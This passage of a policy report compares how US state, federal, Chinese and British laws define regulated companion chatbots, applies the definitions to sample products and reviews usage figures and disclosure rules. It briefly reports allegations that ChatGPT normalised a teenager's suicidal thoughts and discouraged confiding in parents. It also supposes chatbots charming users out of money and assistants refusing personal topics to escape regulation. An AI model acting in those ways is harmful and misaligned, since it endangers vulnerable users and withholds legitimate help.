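| Narrower laws only, mostly on mental-health bots | Delaware, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, New Hampshire, Tennessee, Utah, Vermont |

Two more laws followed in the autumn, both in states already on the list. California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*), and New York's governor signed S9051B on 28 October (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). At the end of October 2026, twelve states had at least fourteen laws on companion or general chatbots. Counting the narrower laws as well brings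 the number of states to twenty.

### What the maker intended

The *GUARD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would bar anyone under 18 from using an "AI companion". The original text defined this by function, as a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, therapeutic communication or other emotional or interpersonal interaction.

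Almost any language model gives adaptive, human-like responses, so a case would have depended on design. The best evidence would have been internal company documents, such as a system prompt telling the model to play a devoted girlfriend, a specification for the feature that messages silent users, or a slide that sets targets for hours of intimate chat. The original bill gave the Attorney General power to subpoena documents, which is necessary to enforce a test of this kind. The Forum describes the test as "designed or marketed", but the definition does not include the word "marketed". Advertising would therefore have helped to prove design, but would not have been enough by itself.

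The wording was imprecise about borderline cases. It would have covered a language tutor that rehearses dinner-party small talk and a program for practising job interviews, since both are designed to facilitate simulated interpersonal interaction. Yet it would have missed a general-purpose assistant that its developer built for research and drafting, no matter how many people talked to it about their marriages, at least until the developer started tuning it for those conversations.

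A company could also avoid a functional test mostly by changing its paperwork. It could delete "companion" from its documents, call the character a wellness assistant and release the same product. This would not always work, because courts can infer a purpose from a product's obvious features, but the regulator would have to argue about the company's motives.

The British government's plan defines regulated chatbots by a narrower purpose. McStay (2026) explains in *Intimate Functionality* that in June 2026 the government announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s, alongside its plan to keep under-16s off social media. The ban would apply to chatbots designed to simulate sexual relationships or role-play. A regulator would have to prove that the developer designed the product specifically for sex or romance, and an operator might avoid the ban by selling a very similar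 character as a friend. The government also promised to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots, but nobody has defined that phrase.

McStay thinks the ban targets the wrong thing. In 2025, McStay and Vian Bakir surveyed 1,009 British users of AI companions aged 13 to 18, whom they found by screening only 1,279 teenagers. Of these, 78 per cent used ChatGPT. Their most common reason for using a companion was to get advice, and only about 5 per cent mentioned romance or sex. Just over half had confided something serious or important to an AI at least once.

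The survey's figure of 79 per cent of teenagers using AI companions depends on counting ChatGPT as one. If the government is worried about teenagers who rely on a chatbot as a confidant, a ban defined by romance will miss nearly all of them. Confiding in ChatGPT may do most of them no harm, however, and the worst harm could be concentrated among the few who want romance. Two-thirds of teenagers said that AI had no effect on their friendships, though McStay reports that 7 per cent were withdrawing into relationships with AI.

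McStay would build the rule around "emulated empathy" instead. The term comes from a technical standard that the engineering body IEEE published in June 2026, and McStay chaired the group that wrote it. It means technology built to seem as if it cares about the user, although it can only detect and respond to emotion. The standard contains 29 recommendations, and its remedies include explaining this limitation to users when they start. That advice is useful to designers, but the concept is too broad to define which chatbots a statute should cover, because McStay finds emulated empathy in every general-purpose assistant tuned to sound warm.

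### What the system can do

California's law avoids the argument about motives. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, a companion chatbot is an AI system that:

- has a natural-language interface;
- gives "adaptive, human-like responses" to user inputs;
- is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions.

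A list of exclusions follows, for customer service among other things.

Nearly every current chatbot has the interface and the human-like responses, so whether the statute covers one depends on the social needs criterion. The statute defines neither "social needs" nor "relationship". The words "including by" are also ambiguous. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship as parts of the definition, but they could also be read as only examples. On that reading, a chatbot with no memory could count if a lonely person found one long conversation with it comforting.

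An investigator could open an account, talk to the product for a few weeks and record whether it remembers, sympathises and keeps up something like a friendship. Evidence from real users would also help, since a product that has met one person's social needs is capable of meeting them. The regulator does not have to prove what the company wanted, or that any user has formed a relationship. It is harder for the company to prove that its product lacks the capability, because it must show that no user could elicit it.

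The statute sets no limit on how much prompting an investigator may use to test what a chatbot can do. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt made GPT-4.5 far more convincing as a human, and users can write similar prompts. If a general-purpose assistant will act as a devoted friend when asked, it is presumably capable of meeting social needs, even if its developer didn't intend that. But the statute applies to the system, not the bare model, so a shop's bot that refuses to discuss anything but parcels should stay outside the definition even if its underlying model could meet those needs.

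Critics mostly complain that the definition includes too much. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that it could cover website chatbots and virtual assistants. The Future of Privacy Forum makes a similar point about tutoring tools and wellness apps. The definition wrongly excludes fewer products. One likely example is the romance game with pre-written dialogue, because the statute's definition of artificial intelligence requires a system to infer how to generate its output. Such a game would not be covered, no matter how attached its players became.

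To fall outside a capability test, a company would have to remove its chatbot's memory or warmth, not just change its marketing. Those features are most of what customers of a companion app pay for. The developer of a general-purpose assistant could remove them more easily, and its users might be safer as a result. Most companies, though, would find it easier to argue that one of the exclusions applies.

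Whether the over-inclusion matters depends on the duties attached to the definition. SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, to tell users that the chatbot is artificial where a reasonable person would be misled, and to remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break. The operator of a homework assistant could meet these duties without much difficulty. But California has since attached much heavier duties to the definition it wrote for these lighter ones. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in July, confirms that "companion chatbot" keeps its existing meaning. At that stage the bill required risk assessments, annual independent audits and, unless a parent changed the settings, limits for children of one hour per conversation and two hours a day.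 Lecher reports that the signed law includes time limits, and Levy reports that it includes audits.

### What the system does in conversation

New York had already taken a different approach. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), which is section 1700 of the state's General Business Law, covers AI systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by:

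- retaining information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalise the interaction and keep the user engaged;
- asking unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user; and
- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

Because of the "and", a system that does only two of these things is not an AI companion, and its operator has no duties under that law.

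Section 1700 is a hybrid, although the Forum files it under behaviour, because its opening words are functional. A regulator has to prove both that somebody designed the system to simulate a relationship and that the system engages in all three kinds of conduct. The conduct may be good evidence of the design, but a language model can also learn to ask about people's feelings from its training data, without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

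A regulator can easily prove memory from the stored facts about a user and the code that inserts them into later conversations. Proving the rest would require many transcripts, from different users over several weeks, because a single chat cannot show an ongoing dialogue. These transcripts are some of the most private records a company holds.

The requirement that a chatbot ask unprompted questions about emotion is the easiest to avoid. If a companion character writes to a user who has been silent for a day, "Are you upset with me?" meets the requirement, but "I missed you yesterday" isn't a question, and "How was work?" is not obviously about emotion. A developer could instruct the model to make statements, and to ask about a feeling only after the user has mentioned one, and the app would lose very little of its appeal. Gluck and Fryc note that bills in Virginia and Tennessee follow New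 York's structure but do not require the questions to be about emotion, which makes the requirement somewhat harder to avoid.

Section 1700 also misses an assistant that never brings up feelings but, whenever the user does, responds warmly and at length, drawing on what it remembers. If a court thought that coaching counted as a human-like relationship, the section might wrongly include a health-coaching app that remembers a patient's diagnosis, asks how they are coping and talks about their family.

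Technology industry groups disagree about whether this wording is too broad. In 2025, California's governor vetoed AB 1064, a bill with almost the same three elements, as slides from WaTech (2025), Washington State's technology agency, show. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* quotes Adam Kovacevich, head of a trade group funded by companies including Google, who wrote that it would be hard to find an AI tool that did not fit the bill's definition. He was exaggerating, because most AI tools do not ask people how they feel. The California Broadband & Video Association, however, opposed another California bill because it used SB 243's definition, and recommended New York's as the narrower alternative, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

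Congress has since moved in New York's direction. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. The committee's version replaces the functional definition with a test of conduct. A chatbot now counts if it simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" in either of two ways. The first is persistently suggesting affection for the user or engaging in interactions that involve the user's emotional disclosures. The second is presenting a persistent character and holding itself out as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. The Forum named its intent-based model after the GUARD Act, but the committee's version no longer fits that model.

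The bill uses "or" where New York used "and", so a companion app would still be covered if it dropped one behaviour. An app that openly presents its character as fictional is covered too. But a user can make an emotional disclosure to almost anything. The digital rights group EFF accepts that the committee narrowed the bill, but thinks it could still apply to a customer-service bot that responds sympathetically to a frustrated customer. The bill excludes chatbots that give only contextual replies and cannot discuss topics outside a narrow purpose. That should exclude the parcel bot, but perhaps not a shop's chatbot that will also chat about the weather. The bill's scope depends heavily on whether "sustained" describes the emotional interaction as well as the relationship, and the grammar allows both readings.

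Given such doubts, companies would have good reason to be cautious. An operator would have to verify that every user of an AI companion is an adult, and would face penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation. The developer of a general-purpose assistant might therefore make it refuse to talk to teenagers about their feelings, which would be bad for a teenager trying to tell somebody about abuse.

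The GUARD Act is still a bill, which the Senate placed on its calendar in May. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four other children's online safety proposals in August, setting up a clash with a package the House had already passed.

### Any software that simulates conversation

Some states have largely stopped distinguishing companion chatbots from others. Eichen and Leong report that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any conversational AI service that is open to the public and primarily simulates human conversation, whether or not it can sustain a relationship. Tobey and colleagues add Connecticut.

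It is easy to prove that a product falls under these laws. A regulator can check by using it for a few minutes, and nobody has to define a relationship or a social need. The laws cover the companion app, the general-purpose assistant and, unless an exception removes it, the parcel bot. The loosest bills of this kind do not mention AI and would have covered ELIZA. Gluck and Fryc warn that they may also cover old customer-service tools that follow a script.

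Companies respond to a definition this wide by seeking exceptions. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported in March 2026 that bills in Colorado, Idaho, Nebraska, Hawaii and Arizona, as then drafted, exempted chatbots housed within another service. It said this could exempt products from Google and Meta, and that Google had supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. One of its sources thought Colorado might remove the exception. Six months later, McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were still seeking wording that would exempt some of their main products. An exception for embedded chatbots is unusually easy to exploit, because a company can qualify by putting an unchanged chatbot inside an app that people already use for something else.

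A wide definition is reasonable if the duties are light. The revised GUARD Act uses two definitions. Operators of nearly all chatbots would have to disclose that the system is not human, but only operators of AI companions would have to check users' ages and bar minors. The original version required age checks for every chatbot, which is much harder to justify for a tool that helps people write spreadsheets.

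A law can also define chatbots broadly but apply a duty only to those with a dangerous capability. According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut's law covers almost every chatbot, but it forbids companies from offering one to minors only if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. As with SB 243, someone must still decide how much prompting a bot can need and still count as capable, but the capabilities are specific harms, which are less vague than meeting social needs.

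### Thresholds of size and risk

Gluck and Fryc also list bills in Utah and Nebraska that would regulate a chatbot only if it gives human-like responses, minors are likely to use it and it has at least a million monthly users. User numbers are relatively easy to audit, and a threshold spares small companies the cost of complying. The American Innovators Network, an industry group, complained that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups.

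But the number of users measures only how many people a product could harm, not how it treats each of them. A companion app with 50,000 devoted users would be exempt under a million-user threshold, while a homework helper with two million would be covered. A company approaching the threshold could avoid it by splitting its characters across several apps, unless the law added their users together. Size is a better way to decide which of the companies already covered should have extra duties, such as commissioning an audit.

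### Regulating features instead of a category

New York's second law mostly does not distinguish companions from other chatbots. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), or S9051B, applies to any "covered AI companion", defined as a generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. That describes almost every current chatbot. The law prohibits operators from providing minors with twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, such as output suggesting that the system is human. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

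Parts of section 1700 reappear in this list, but each is now a prohibited feature by itself. Asking an unprompted question about emotions is one, and using personal information that the user gave in an earlier session is another. A developer who removed the emotional questions and kept the memory might escape section 1700, but would still violate S9051B if the user was a child.

Prohibiting specific behaviours has an advantage over defining a category. When the law defines companions by a set of behaviours, a company can drop one of them and escape all its duties while selling a product that is nearly as harmful. If each behaviour is prohibited separately, a company that drops one must still comply with the other prohibitions. The regulator's task is also simpler because, in principle, one transcript of a conversation with a child could prove a violation, without evidence of the product's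 purpose or other conduct.

S9051B allows an operator to offer the listed features only if the user is not a known minor and the operator has used an approved method to check. In effect, the developer of a general-purpose assistant has to check the ages of its New York users or remove the features for all of them. The law exempts customer-service and research tools, among others, but only if they cannot respond on other topics, and few assistants could meet that condition.

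S9051B also moves the vagueness from the definition to the prohibitions. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined, which raises the question of where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The wide scope makes this harder to answer, because a court could interpret a ban on flattery more easily if the statute covered only romance apps. Under S9051B, it may have to decide when praise from a homework assistant, such as "Great question!", becomes unlawful. The Attorney General can issue regulations to clarify such points, but can also use them to add features to the list.

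### China's measures

China chose a much narrower category. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), its rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to services that simulate a person's personality, thought patterns and way of communicating in order to provide "ongoing emotional interaction". They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research where these involve no such interaction. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 was broader, because it did not require emotional interaction to be ongoing and did not list these exclusions.

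The test combines purpose with conduct. Like section 1700, it focuses on continuing relationships, but no single behaviour is essential, so a developer cannot avoid it just by turning the chatbot's questions into statements. A provider could still dispute how many conversations make an interaction "ongoing", or when a work assistant's sympathy becomes emotional interaction.

Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists customer service as a promising field for human-like services, which seems odd because the rules exclude it. Both can be true if the exclusion depends on what the service does. A shop's bot that answers questions about deliveries is outside the rules, but one that befriends customers may be inside them. On that reading, a company could not avoid the rules merely by calling its product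 customer service.

Within the category, China also sets stricter rules for minors. Providers may not offer them virtual partners or virtual family members, a ban that resembles the British plan, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. A provider's size affects its duties but not whether it is covered. Providers must carry out a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones.

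A provider that wrongly concludes its chatbot isn't covered risks a smaller fine in China than under the GUARD Act. Latham & Watkins put the largest Chinese fine at 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, for violations that endanger life or health with harmful results, although the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service. An American operator facing $250,000 for each violation would need to know much more precisely whether its product was covered.

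## Applying the definitions to real systems

The definitions are easiest to compare on a fixed set of products. The parcel bot, the general-purpose assistant and the companion app are the obvious ones to start with. Three less tidy products make the comparison harder:

- a video-game character, an innkeeper in a fantasy game who talks only about the game's world;
- a voice speaker in a kitchen, which sets timers, plays music and answers questions but remembers nothing from earlier conversations;
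- Bella, the persona on a cosmetics shop's website, which remembers what customers buy and anything else they mention, and will chat about any subject, but asks questions only about products.

All six systems run on language models. The assistant keeps notes about its users but doesn't ask about their feelings unless users mention them first. The last column of the table applies a marketing test, which covers a product only if its operator advertises it as a friend, partner or confidant.

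| Product | SB 243 (California) | Section 1700 (New York) | S9051B (New York) | Marketing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel bot | Out | Out | Out, if it can discuss only parcels | Out |
| General-purpose assistant | Probably in | Probably out | In | Out |
| Companion app | In | In, if it asks unprompted about feelings | In | In |
| Game character | Out, if it keeps to the game | Out | In | Out |
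| Voice speaker | Out | Out | In | Out |
| Bella, the shop persona | Probably in | Out | In | Out |

The marketing test gives the clearest results, but it covers only the companion app. S9051B covers every system except a well-confined parcel bot, though an operator whose product has none of the twelve listed features doesn't have to change anything.

The innkeeper's results are the least obvious. SB 243 excludes a game character if its replies are limited to the game and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A storyline about a soldier's nightmares after a battle is part of the game but also concerns mental health, so on a literal reading an innkeeper that discusses it loses the exclusion. An investigator would still have to show that the innkeeper could meet a player's social needs before it counted as a companion chatbot. Section 1700 has no exclusion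 for games, but one is hardly necessary because the innkeeper talks about the hero's quest and not about matters personal to the player.

The New York State Senate's S9051B also has no exclusion for games, and its list of unsafe features includes output suggesting that the system is a fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions. A game's innkeeper who complains about his sore feet meets that description. The publisher would have to check the ages of its New York players or go back to pre-written lines, which are not generative AI.

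SB 243 also excludes stand-alone speakers if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to elicit an emotional response. A speaker that tells jokes might not qualify, because a joke can elicit an emotional response. But a speaker without memory is probably not a companion chatbot anyway, so the exclusion matters mainly for speakers that could sustain a relationship but don't. The exclusion also covers only the device, so it doesn't apply to the same voice assistant on a phone. S9051B expressly includes systems that people talk to aloud. Because families share speakers, an operator that has checked the account holder's age still doesn't know whether the account holder or a child is speaking.

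### What the exclusions really exclude

Legislators have tried to spare ordinary business software in all of these laws, and they have drafted the exclusion in quite different ways.

California's SB 243 excludes any bot that is "used only for" customer service, technical assistance and a few similar purposes. The phrase doesn't specify whose use counts. The shop would argue that it uses Bella only to serve customers. But a customer who talks to Bella every evening about a divorce is also using it for something else. If the customer's use counts, one person could change the product's legal status without the shop knowing. If only the shop's purpose counts, the exclusion becomes a functional test, and operators can relabel their products to fit it.

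A court might look for something in between, such as whether the shop knew about these conversations or designed Bella to encourage them. Bella would probably be in scope on that approach, because a shop should expect customers to confide in a bot that remembers personal details and can chat about anything.

S9051B exempts a system that its operator offers "solely" for customer service, but only if the system is "unable to respond" on other topics. An investigator can check this by asking the bot about football. Bella fails this test, while the parcel bot's result depends on how well its developer has restricted it, because a language model will discuss almost anything by default. Instructing the bot to stick to parcels or filtering out other subjects usually works, but neither works every time. Only a bot that picks from pre-written replies is strictly unable to discuss other topics, and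 it needs no exemption because it isn't generative. Courts will therefore have to read "unable" as "unable in ordinary use" if the exemption is to help anyone.

The two New York laws also treat the general-purpose assistant differently. Section 1700, which is already in force, excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. Because this test is based on marketing, an assistant sold for drafting and research can reasonably claim the exclusion, whatever else its users discuss. S9051B borrows section 1700's definition of an AI companion but not its exclusions. Its own exemption for efficiency and research tools replaces "primarily" with "solely" and adds the condition about other topics, so the assistant doesn't qualify. Both laws exempt software for a company's own staff without any condition on topics. A 17-year-old apprentice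 could therefore have features on a work account that the operator is not allowed to offer them at home.

The Washington Legislature's *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026), usually called HB 2225, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition resembles California's but does not require the chatbot to be capable of meeting social needs. The law excludes customer-service bots, but a bot loses this exclusion if it sustains a relationship across several interactions and its output is likely to elicit emotional responses.

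Pinto and Nalaschi (2026), in *Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill with Private Right of Action*, object that the relationship condition only repeats the definition, and that the law does not explain what counts as "emotional" or how to measure it. The condition differs slightly from the definition, because the exclusion depends on what a chatbot does rather than what it is able to do. A chatbot that could remember customers therefore still qualifies for the exclusion as long as its operator leaves the memory off.

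The two conditions together give a sensible result for the parcel bot. News that a birthday present is lost will upset some customers, but the bot doesn't remember them afterwards, so it stays out of scope. Bella does remember customers, and one who reads "How lovely that you said yes!" presumably feels something, so the shop would probably lose the exclusion. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) warns that any company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty may easily be running a "companion" under this law.

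That seems the right result for a persona built to befriend customers. Washington's version is the most sensible of the three because it withdraws the exclusion when a bot starts behaving in the way that worries legislators. But "emotional" needs a definition, since a returning customer who laughs at a bot's joke has also had an emotional response.

### How a software update changes the answer

A product can move into scope without anyone deciding to build a companion. Suppose the parcel bot's developer improves it in three releases.

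The first release lets the bot chat about anything, because customers found the refusals irritating. This change ends its exemption under S9051B. California's and Washington's laws probably still don't apply, because the bot keeps no memory of any customer and can hardly sustain a relationship.

The second release adds memory, so the bot can now resume last week's conversation about a customer's new baby. Both laws may well cover this version. Pinto and Nalaschi think Washington's definition could cover many common chatbots as long as they recognise users between sessions. Memory by itself would have mattered much less, because a bot that recalls only that a customer prefers morning deliveries is still doing customer service.

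In the third release the bot asks, unprompted, how the customer is coping. It now does all three things that section 1700 requires, though a regulator would also have to prove that the developer designed it to simulate a relationship. The marketing test would still not cover the bot, because the shop has only ever advertised it for parcel tracking.

Turning a feature off does not always change how a chatbot is classified. From July 2027, California's SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, requires operators to disable a chatbot's lasting memory by default for children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). A chatbot with its memory switched off in this way probably remains a companion chatbot, because the law keeps SB 243's capability test and somebody can still change the default. To take the chatbot out of scope, the developer would have to remove the memory altogether.

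### The general-purpose assistant

General-purpose assistants are the hardest product to classify because the same software can draft a tenancy letter and discuss the user's marriage. Eichen and Leong expect California's definition to capture some of them. The exclusion for productivity tools doesn't exempt an assistant that people also confide in. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports that in Britain, by contrast, general-purpose assistants have fallen outside the narrow definitions in the Online Safety Act, although the Act now applies to generative AI services.

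How much this matters depends partly on how many people use assistants for company or emotional support. The best-known figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used software to classify a representative sample of conversations. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has published two studies. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) searched about 4.5 million conversations for those that people began out of emotional or psychological need. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

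| Assistant and year | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Messages about games or role-play | 0.4% |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | "Expressing": reflection, exploration and play | 11% |
| Claude, 2025 | Conversations from emotional or psychological need | 2.9% |
| Claude, 2025 | Companionship and role-play | under 0.5% |
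| Claude, 2026 | Conversations seeking personal guidance | about 6% |

The three ChatGPT figures come from the same study, so much of the variation reflects the choice of category. The rise in the Claude figures from 2.9 to 6 per cent doesn't show a trend, because the 6 per cent counts guidance conversations on many subjects. Only 12 per cent of these were about relationships, or roughly 0.7 per cent of all conversations in 2026. Most of the rest were about health, careers and money.

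Even 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages is about 47 million a day, or 330 million a week. The United Nations University article *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* nevertheless treats the low shares as proof that AI's role as therapist and companion is a myth.

Estimating the number of people from the number of messages takes more care. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports 700 million weekly users, and 2 per cent of that is 14 million people. But that figure is a guess, because it assumes that the share of users equals the share of messages, which nobody has shown. If everyone who sent such messages sent only one a week, about 330 million people would be sending them, nearly half of all users. If each sent a hundred a week, the number would be 3.3 million. It would fall below a million only if each sent nearly fifty a day.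 So it is safe to say that millions of people use ChatGPT this way.

The figures do not show that any of these people depend on ChatGPT or have come to harm, since a message about relationships may only ask how to word an apology to a sister. The figures also cannot show that assistants are harmless, because a few heavy users could account for most of the messages. Anthropic did not analyse individual users in its 2025 study and says that this makes emotional dependency difficult to study.

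Claude's figures also reflect how Anthropic built it. Under 0.1 per cent of conversations involved romantic or sexual role-play, which Anthropic attributes to training Claude to discourage it. An assistant whose system prompt encourages flirting could have a much higher share. Claude is also open only to adults, so the figures don't cover the children whom most of these laws are meant to protect.

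Surveys of teenagers give much higher numbers. Gizmodo contrasts OpenAI's 2 per cent with a finding by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, that about a third of teenagers use chatbots for social interaction and relationships. Both can be right, because OpenAI counted messages and Common Sense Media counted people. A teenager who sends 98 messages about homework and two about a quarrel with a friend is counted in Common Sense Media's third, but only 2 per cent of that teenager's messages are personal. The share of people is more useful for a law on companion chatbots, but the companies best placed to measure it have mostly published the share of messages.

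Anthropic's 2025 study found that in longer conversations, coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship, although the user had not come for that. This is a further difficulty for any definition that classifies whole products, since neither the operator's marketing nor the user's first message would have revealed the change.

### Tutors, coding tools and the quarrel over breadth

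Industry groups argue that definitions wide enough to include the assistant also include many products that nobody is worried about. The Business Council, a New York business lobby, opposed the bill that became S9051B in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which lists homework tools, language-learning apps, coding assistants and shopping assistants as examples. CCIA, a trade association of technology firms, adds research tools in *S 9051/A 10379* (2026). It also predicts, without offering evidence, that the bill would drive teenagers to foreign or grey-market companion apps.

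Both groups were writing about earlier drafts. The New York State Senate's first version would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" when talking to minors, which the Business Council rightly said would disrupt ordinary conversation. The final version dropped that ban and individuals' right to sue, which the Business Council had also opposed. It changed the name of the regulated product from "advanced chatbot" to "covered AI companion" but hardly changed the definition, so the complaint about breadth still applies.

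The laws treat coding and tutoring tools differently. SB 243 excludes a coding assistant that people use only for technical help, but it has no general exclusion for education, so a warm tutoring chatbot with a good memory could be covered. Adam's Law excludes colleges that offer a chatbot solely for educational use. Washington's law excludes tools for schools that support specific parts of the curriculum and do not provide open-ended companionship. Section 1700 would rarely cover either kind of tool. S9051B has no exclusion for education and covers either kind of tool if it can respond off topic.

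S9051B bans output framed as the system's personal opinion. The Business Council gives the example of a tutor that tells a pupil "I think you did a great job on that answer", which is plainly an opinion. The rule on memory is a bigger problem for tutors. When the user is a minor, an operator may not use information about the user's health or personal matters from a previous session, or from more than twelve hours earlier. A reading tutor would break this rule if a pupil mentioned dyslexia on Monday and it took that into account on Tuesday, although doing so is part of teaching the pupil well.

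The bill would remove features from such tools without banning the tools themselves, so the Business Council exaggerates when it says the bill would effectively ban minors from using them. But a small company might find it cheaper to exclude minors than to check everyone's age or rebuild its tutor, and those pupils would then lose the tutor.

The objection to the industry's position is that a narrow definition would miss the products young people confide in. McStay's British survey supports this, since most teenage users of AI companions in it used ChatGPT. So does the origin of California's new law. According to a press release from the California State Senate, the law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died in 2025 after using ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not sell as a companion app. *As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action* (Gioino, 2026) reports his family's allegation that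 ChatGPT normalised his suicidal thoughts, and a claim by the state of Arizona that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents things. No court has yet ruled on these claims. The marketing test would have excluded ChatGPT, and section 1700 probably would too.

Arizona and seven other states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Levy reports that they relied on consumer protection law. A state can therefore sue an assistant's operator without first proving that the assistant is a companion. But such a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, whereas a companion law can require a suicide protocol before anyone is harmed.

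If operators made their assistants refuse personal subjects to stay out of scope, people who cannot reach or afford a professional may lose most. In Anthropic's 2026 study, some people told Claude they had turned to AI for this reason.

The industry's best examples concern particular features, so a drafter could address them feature by feature. No tutor or coding tool needs to encourage a child to keep secrets from adults, so the prohibition on doing so can safely apply to every chatbot. But tutors ordinarily remember a pupil's difficulties and give opinions on essays. A legislator could restrict those two features only in products that also sustain a personal relationship with the user, much as Washington's law excludes business bots.

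## Deception: when a system must say it is not human

Once a law defines which systems it covers, legislators must decide what the operators of those systems owe people. Disclosure is the natural duty to start with, because telling people they are dealing with software is easy and hardly anybody opposes it in principle. People disagree about when the duty should apply.

A notice at the top of the screen also addresses only one kind of deception, in which the system never mentions that it is software. The system can still say that it is human, or admit to being software and then claim twenty years' experience as a nurse.

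### Four triggers for a notice

California's bot law applies only when someone intends to deceive. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) created the law, which took effect in July 2019. Its main rule, now *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead that person about its artificial identity. To break the rule, someone must do this to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable.

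According to Steptoe's *No Bots About It*, the drafters were thinking partly of Twitter bots that interfere in elections. Schwartz (2019) warned lawyers early on that the prohibition had significant built-in limits, and thought it would leave public-service bots largely unaffected.

It also leaves most shops unaffected. Suppose a shop names its parcel bot Emma, adds a photograph of a woman and hopes customers will take it for a member of staff. If the bot gives them accurate information about their parcels, the shop has not deceived them about the content, so it has not broken this law. The law might also not cover a bot that charms a widower into sending it money, since a gift is neither a purchase nor a sale, although ordinary fraud law would still apply.

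The argument for this trigger is that it punishes only people who set out to deceive, and leaves jokes, art and harmless automation alone. But intent is hard to prove, and here a regulator has to prove one intention about the bot's identity and another about its message. Two members of the State Assembly tried to amend the law through the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which a committee shelved that August.

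Under SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, an operator must disclose that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is, whatever the operator intended. Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This test exempts plainly artificial apps and avoids the need to prove a company's motive, but it makes the duty harder to predict. Jones and Bergen's experiments showed that a paragraph of instructions can decide whether most people take a model for a human, so an operator could acquire the duty by rewriting a chatbot's persona. The test also doesn't protect adults who are misled when a reasonable person would not be. And because SB 243 covers only companion chatbots, it doesn't apply to Emma, which customers are probably more likely to mistake for a human than any companion app.

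By contrast, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires a notice whenever an AI system deals directly with people, unless it is obvious that the system is AI. A provider that relies on this exception must show that it applies.

New York and Washington require operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, whether or not the chatbot seems human. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), the operator must do this at the start of any interaction, but the opening notice is required at most once a day. If the interaction continues, the operator must repeat the notice at least every three hours. Washington's law, which the governor signed in March 2026 according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, sets the same three-hour interval for adults. The final text, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed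 Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), shortens it to an hour for users the operator knows to be minors and for chatbots directed at minors.

| Law | When the operator or provider owes a notice | Main thing in dispute | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | When someone uses a bot to deceive for a sale or a vote | Intent | None |
| California, SB 243 | When a reasonable person would take a companion chatbot for a human | Appearance | Every three hours for known minors |
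| EU, Article 50(1) | In every direct interaction, unless the AI is obvious | Whether it was obvious | In riskier settings, according to guidelines |
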